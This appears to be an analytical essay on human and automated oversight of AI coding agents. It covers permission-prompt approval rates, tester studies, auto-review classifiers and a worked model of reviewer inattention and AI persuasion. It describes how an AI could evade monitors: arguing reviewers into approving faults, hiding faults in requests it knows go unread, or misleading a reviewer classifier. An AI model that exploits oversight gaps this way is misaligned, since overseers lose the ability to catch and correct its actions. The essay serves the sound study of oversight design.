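Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The increase could mean that people have become less careful, or that the agent now makes fewer bad requests.

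A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by the company's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 720 would have needed a user's permission. A separate AI reviewed them instead and approved 713, or 99%. A tireless human overseer might have approved about as many.

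Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they can refuse. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and give users more to disagree with. But many of these rejections may be about users' preferences rather than mistakes in the plans.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to learn whether people notice dangerous requests. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, an AI check that decides on requests in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

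Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that inattentive people approve. In the laboratory task with simulated server activity, people whose attention had lapsed still guessed "malicious" more than half the time, but a false alarm in that task didn't interrupt anything they were trying to finish.

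The drop from 17% to 5% may exaggerate the effect of fatigue. People who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts, so the group with 50 or more could contain a larger share of careless people from the start. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, when fatigue can't explain much. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why auto mode was becoming the default.

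Having both a person and auto mode check the same commands would have helped very little. Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and testers refused 6 of those, or 5%. If testers' mistakes had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16. The dangerous commands that auto mode allowed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well.

The experiment measures how many ordinary faults people let through. It provides little evidence about persuasion, because only the command in the prompt changed and Claude wasn't arguing for it.

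Many users also change the default themselves. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some commands without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off, as Grigorev's were. Trębacz and colleagues report similar habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". So people tired of answering requests often set them to be approved automatically.

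### When software answers first

Both companies now offer an AI reviewer that answers most requests for the user. In OpenAI's sample, 3 of the 10,000 actions stopped for a person to decide, instead of 720. This could partly solve the problem of rarity, because when the reviewer removes harmless requests, a larger share of those that reach a person will be risky. An email filter has the opposite effect, since it removes attacks and makes the remaining ones harder to notice among mostly harmless messages. People should also find it easier to take 3 requests seriously than 720.

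When auto mode wrongly approves a dangerous action, the person never sees it. Anthropic found that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. The company recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible if they review them carefully, but Anthropic's own testers mostly didn't review carefully.

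Anthropic's engineers designed auto mode to read the user's messages and the commands that Claude wants to run, but not Claude's explanations or the output of its tools. They worried that Claude might otherwise talk auto mode into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. When they included the explanations and tool output, auto mode did worse at catching actions that went too far.

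This is some of the best evidence for making overseers study an AI's work rather than its arguments, although the reviewer was a language model and the engineers added two kinds of material at once. When they showed the reviewer only the commands, it missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Someone who judges an action without context may refuse too much.

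OpenAI's software reviewer doesn't get bored as a person might, but it can still be manipulated. Trębacz and colleagues found that testers could sometimes mislead it into approving commands, and they warn that a scheming model could make a harmful request look innocent.

### Overseers who check and still miss the fault

A person can also approve bad work after making a real effort to check it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular AI users. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless". Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Some deliberately let their attention drop on unimportant tasks, while others only realised they hadn't been checking when something went wrong.

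The researchers then gave 36 people a coding agent and six short Python tasks each. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a defect that the check didn't catch. The code had to pass the check before participants could move on, but the instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39%. Few of the failures came from not checking at all:

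| How far participants got | Silent defects (out of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than the compulsory check | 65 |
| Tested something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two by less targeted means. The largest loss was between the first two rows, where people did things like rerun the task's example or ask the agent to check its own code. In one task, the code for a customer's bill ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not have revealed this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should have been zero.

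These people were busy, and in 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Overseers like this don't fit the assumption behind the protective view, that someone who misses faults is at least not taking in the AI's messages.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though fixing a defect itself takes time. They also spent 62% of the time not typing when they succeeded, compared with 43% when they failed. Dissanayake and colleagues think they may have been reading or reasoning during these pauses. An employer who measured engagement by keystrokes could easily conclude that the most successful reviewers were disengaged.

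A visible failure may make people more attentive, but a single good result may be enough to make them relax again. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Showing people their results seems to have helped more. Halfway through the experiment, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. Practice with the tasks could explain some of this. One participant also said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. That suspicion is useful in an experiment, but it is hard to keep up through months of good work.

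### Do experienced users check less often but better?

Someone could object that approval rates measure the wrong thing. A skilled overseer may let an agent do routine work, watch its general direction, and step in when something looks wrong, in which case approving every action would be a habit of beginners.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some support for this. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between the user's instruction and the point where it stops. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still actively monitor the agent.

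The increase could have more ordinary explanations. New users who approve each action can stop Claude by refusing a request, so they rarely need to interrupt it. Once users turn off these requests, they can stop Claude partway through a turn only by interrupting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Decoder, a technology news site, played down the increase, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubled, rising by four percentage points, but more than 90% of turns still went uninterrupted.

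The reasons users interrupt Claude matter more than how often they do it. Anthropic used Claude to sort a large sample of interruptions and found that the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped it because they already had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. Preventing a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed. Interruptions show that somebody is watching, but many come from people who are impatient or have changed their minds.

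In the Python experiment, participants who rated themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, compared with 39% for intermediate programmers and 17% for beginners. These percentages are rough because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Dissanayake and colleagues detected no difference in thoroughness or success between people who often gave AI agents long tasks and people who seldom did.

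Some people probably check less often but better because they know the work well. Months with an agent may teach people when it tends to go wrong, but the experiment provides no evidence that this experience makes them better at finding a fault they haven't seen before. A beginner who delegates for a year could pick up the expert's relaxed habits without the knowledge that makes those habits fairly safe.

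The agent can also help experienced users by stopping to ask for guidance. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. When it asks, the default is again that work waits until someone answers. This protects against faults the agent recognises as possible, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask, and neither will one that is trying to get something past its overseer.

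Watching and interrupting also works only when the overseer can stop or undo the damage in time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, so an overseer could undo most mistakes. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

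## When inattention lowers the number of errors: a worked calculation

Tired people tend to wave an agent's requests through, but some systems hold whatever nobody has examined. A small model shows how much depends on that default. It needs four numbers, all invented here:

- a, the share of items the overseer examines
- d, the chance that an item goes through if the overseer doesn't examine it
- h, the chance that an examination catches an ordinary fault
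- p, the chance that the AI's argument wins over an overseer who would otherwise have caught the fault.

A fault can get through because the overseer doesn't examine it and the default lets it pass, or because the overseer examines it and fails to catch it. For ordinary faults:

share missed = (1 − a)d + a(1 − h)

To stop an argued fault, the overseer has to spot it and also resist the argument, so the chance of catching it falls from h to h(1 − p):

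share missed = (1 − a)d + a[1 − h(1 − p)]

This is close to McGuire's two-step model of persuasion, with a default added for messages that nobody receives.

Suppose that h is 0.8 and p is 0.6. An overseer who examines a faulty item then misses 20% of ordinary faults and 68% of argued ones. The table shows what happens when boredom cuts the share of items examined from 90% to 40%:

| Chance that an unexamined item goes through (d) | Ordinary faults missed | Argued faults missed | Good work held up unexamined |
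|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 27.5% → 65% | 70.7% → 84.2% | 0.5% → 3% |
| 0.5 | 23% → 38% | 66.2% → 57.2% | 5% → 30% |
| 0.05 | 18.5% → 11% | 61.7% → 30.2% | 9.5% → 57% |

When nearly everything goes through by default, boredom makes the overseer worse at stopping both argued and ordinary faults. When the share that goes through by default is 0.5, a bored overseer stops somewhat more argued faults but fewer ordinary ones. At 0.05, fewer faults of either kind get through, but the system also holds up more than half of the good work.

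In every row, arguing for a fault raises its chance of getting through by 43.2 percentage points when the overseer is alert and by 19.2 when the overseer is bored. The difference between the two formulas is ahp, which doesn't contain d. So in this model boredom always makes the AI's arguments less effective, as the protective view holds. But the AI may not need to argue if the fault would have gotten through anyway.

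An organisation could easily mistake the change for an improvement. Reviewers find 72% of ordinary faults at first and 32% later, so they report fewer than half as many. With d at 0.95, the number they miss more than doubles. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which uses a similar formula for institutions that review AI output, notes that the institutions' feedback responds only to the errors they observe.

### When less attention helps

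When an overseer skips an item, the default decides it. Skipping reduces misses only if the default lets through a smaller share of faults, d, than the overseer would. For ordinary faults, d has to be below 1 − h, or 0.2. For argued faults, it has to be below 1 − h(1 − p), or 0.68. If d is between these values, skipping reduces misses of argued faults but increases misses of ordinary ones.

The thresholds don't depend on how much the overseer already examines, so if skipping one item reduces misses, skipping all of them reduces misses most. With d below 0.2, the overseer in the model minimises misses by examining nothing, and the organisation is relying on a default block that doesn't need an overseer.

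If the AI argues for a share r of the faults, the threshold for total misses is 1 − h(1 − rp). This is about 0.24 when there are ten ordinary faults for every argued one, and about 0.64 if that ratio is reversed.

Weighting faults by harm affects the threshold in the same way as changing their proportions. Suppose there are ten ordinary faults for each argued one, but an argued fault does ten times as much damage. The two kinds then do equal damage in total, and the threshold rises from 0.24 to 0.44. If an argued fault does a hundred times as much damage, the threshold is 0.64 again. That might be a fair weight for an AI that deliberately argues for something dangerous. But an honest agent that explains its own mistake has probably not made a worse mistake than one that says nothing.

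These thresholds also ignore the harm of holding up sound work. Take the ten-to-one mix again, with d at 0.05 and one item in 100 faulty. Skipping a faulty item lowers its chance of getting through from 24% to 5%, but few items are faulty, and the system holds up nearly all the sound items that the overseer skips. Skipping is therefore worthwhile only if a missed fault is about 490 times as bad as holding up a sound item, or about 150 times if the AI argues for every fault. These figures would be somewhat lower if examiners also stopped some sound work, as real ones do. Losing a production database might well be bad enough to justify skipping, but most faults in an agent's code would not be.

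Someone also has to deal with the held items eventually. If the same bored reviewer works through the backlog, many of the faults will get through then.

Examining work also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers whose instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, and caught everything, so it was worth doing if the error rate was above 4.5%. If we use the same figures and assume that unexamined work is accepted, a full check by a reviewer who catches 80% of faults is worth doing only if the error rate is above 5.6%. For a reviewer who catches only 32%, because the AI argues for all its faults, the threshold is 14%. A persuasive AI therefore makes careful checking a poorer use of time, which could lead people to disengage.

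### How realistic are these numbers?

An 80% chance of catching a fault is probably generous. The people whom Dissanayake and colleagues asked to oversee a coding agent fixed 39% of its silent defects, and the rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The next table shows how low d has to be before less attention reduces misses:

| Chance of catching an ordinary fault (h) | Ordinary faults | Argued faults, p = 0.2 | Argued faults, p = 0.6 |
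|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Inattention looks best when an attentive reviewer catches few faults. With h at 0.4, a gate that stopped half of all items at random would catch more ordinary faults than the reviewer. But it would also stop half of the good work, so the comparison shows how weak the reviewer is more than it supports using the gate.

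One can estimate p by comparing how often people answer correctly with and without a misleading argument. In the quiz where Claude argued for right or wrong answers, people who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right, and people whom Claude tried to mislead got 55.1% (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). The misleading arguments therefore reduced correct answers by about a fifth, so p is about 0.2. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 gives a similar value.

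Ordinary explanations may do less. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people whether an AI had correctly answered hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, and 58% when they also saw an explanation in its favour. This difference implies a p of about 0.08, but it could easily be due to chance. A group that saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 46.9% of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation also raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74%, a benefit not included in the model.

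*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) gives a more direct measure, using 14 AI models that judged answers with and without explanations. When a model had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36% to 39% of the time with a plausible explanation, and 10% of the time with empty text that gave no support for the answer. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain ones.

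People may be easier to persuade when the AI has a good record. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had been right until then persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the AI that was always wrong still persuaded people 48% of the time. These figures include some arguments for right answers, but the AI was little more persuasive when it argued for those than for false ones.

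So 0.6 seems high for an unfamiliar AI but possible for one that an overseer has learned to trust. If p is 0.2 and d is 0.5, boredom raises the share of argued faults missed from 37.4% to 44.4%, whereas in the first table it lowered that share. Inattention therefore helps only if the AI is very persuasive, the overseer is bad at catching faults, or the default is strict.

The default is hard to measure because it depends on both how the software works and what people do. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, although nothing could run without their approval. If they approved everything they hadn't read and caught 80% of the dangerous commands they had read, they read about 17% of the dangerous commands. But they may instead have read every command and recognised few of the dangerous ones.

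Patent offices also have a strict formal default, because an application doesn't become a patent until an examiner grants it. But *Flow-by-Flow* describes research which found that when promotion cut the time examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

### Adding skimming

So far, the overseer has either examined an item properly or ignored it, but an overseer can also skim. Suppose that skimming catches 40% of ordinary faults. This is roughly the rate for the AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* when they checked only part of a draft, catching 32% of defects with one lookup and 48% with three. Suppose also that the skimmer takes in the AI's argument but doesn't think of objections, so the argument succeeds 90% of the time instead of 60%.

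| What the overseer does with a faulty item | Ordinary fault gets through | Argued fault gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Examines the work and reads the argument | 20% | 68% |
| Skims both | 60% | 96% |
| Ignores both, d = 0.95 | 95% | 95% |
| Ignores both, d = 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores both, d = 0.05 | 5% | 5% |

When d is 0.5, skimming is worse than either careful examination or not looking, for both kinds of fault. When d is 0.95, skimming still catches many ordinary faults that an absent overseer would let through, but it doesn't help against argued ones.

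Boredom can therefore do more harm if people start to skim than if they stop looking. With d at 0.5, the overseer who examined 90% of items and ignored 10% missed 66.2% of argued faults. If this person now examines 40%, skims 50% and still ignores 10%, the share missed rises to 80.2%. If they ignore that 50% instead of skimming it, the share falls to 57.2%. Ordinary misses rise to 43% with skimming, compared with 38% if the overseer ignores those items.

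The 90% is the least reliable number here. If arguments succeed against a skimmer less than 20% of the time, perhaps because the skimmer barely notices them, skimming catches more argued faults than careful reading does. A skimmer who looks only at the work misses 60% of argued faults, compared with 68% for someone who reads everything carefully. A careful overseer who looks only at the work misses 20%, provided the explanation contained nothing useful.

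Most experiments show little about how skimmers respond, because researchers try to make people read. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) made the explanations appear word by word so that their 320 participants wouldn't skip them. The explanations led people to follow the AI more often, including when it was wrong, and didn't make their decisions more accurate. People free to skip the text might have relied on the AI less, or they might have picked up the explanation's conclusion and relied on the AI just as much.

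### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that faults fall at random among the requests an overseer examines and those it ignores. An AI that knows which requests its overseer ignores could choose where to put them. If the default is lax, it can hide faults in the ignored requests. If the default is strict, it can put them in the requests the overseer reads and argue for them. Its chance of success is then the larger of d and 0.68, as long as the overseer examines some requests and ignores others. In the bottom row of the first table, the bored overseer missed only 30.2% of argued faults. Against this AI, it would miss 68%, and boredom would give no protection.

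An AI could also change what it writes. *Persuading an inattentive and privately informed receiver* (Dall'Ara, 2024) presents an economic model of a sender who wants someone to take a particular action. The receiver chooses how much effort to spend on attention, sees the sender's information with a probability equal to that effort, and otherwise acts on prior beliefs. Under some assumptions, the sender reveals more when attention is a slight burden than when it is no burden, because otherwise the receiver wouldn't bother to look. Slight inattention could therefore make an AI more informative. But the sender in this model can only withhold facts, not invent them as an AI might. An AI also has no reason to attract attention if its overseer usually approves things unread.

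The model also keeps h fixed no matter how many items the overseer examines. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who tires as requests pile up. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the system sent the reviewer only some of the requests.

Persuasion may also change with time. If an agent's record raised p from 0.2 to 0.6 over several months, the threshold for argued faults would rise from 0.36 to 0.68. However, Jones and colleagues found that people relied on the AI heavily from the start and lost trust only when they saw evidence that it was wrong. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, with no clear fall when it argued for right ones. That looks more like growing suspicion than drifting attention, because drifting attention should have weakened both. But people followed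 the correct advice so often that a fall there may have been harder to detect.

Repeated persuasion had little effect in the longest test. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of their 3,160 participants an assistant that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, these participants' views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after one openly persuasive conversation. Weekly surveys showed no clear build-up of the effect. But 40% of the people with the persuasive assistant never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, whereas a coding agent that explains every request gets far more chances to persuade.

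Several overseers might catch what one misses. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the usual calculation that if one person finds 70% of targets, two independent people find 91% and three find 97.3%. But real pairs may not be independent. In Cymek's simulated mammogram-reading task, second inspectors who could see the first inspector's marks spent less time searching, while those who couldn't see them showed no such loss of effort.

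Suppose two bored overseers, each with d at 0.95, both have to approve each item. If they judged items independently, the share of ordinary faults missed would fall from 65% to 42%, and the share of argued faults missed from 84% to 71%. But an argument that convinces the first overseer will often convince the second, so the true figure for argued faults is probably between 71% and 84%.
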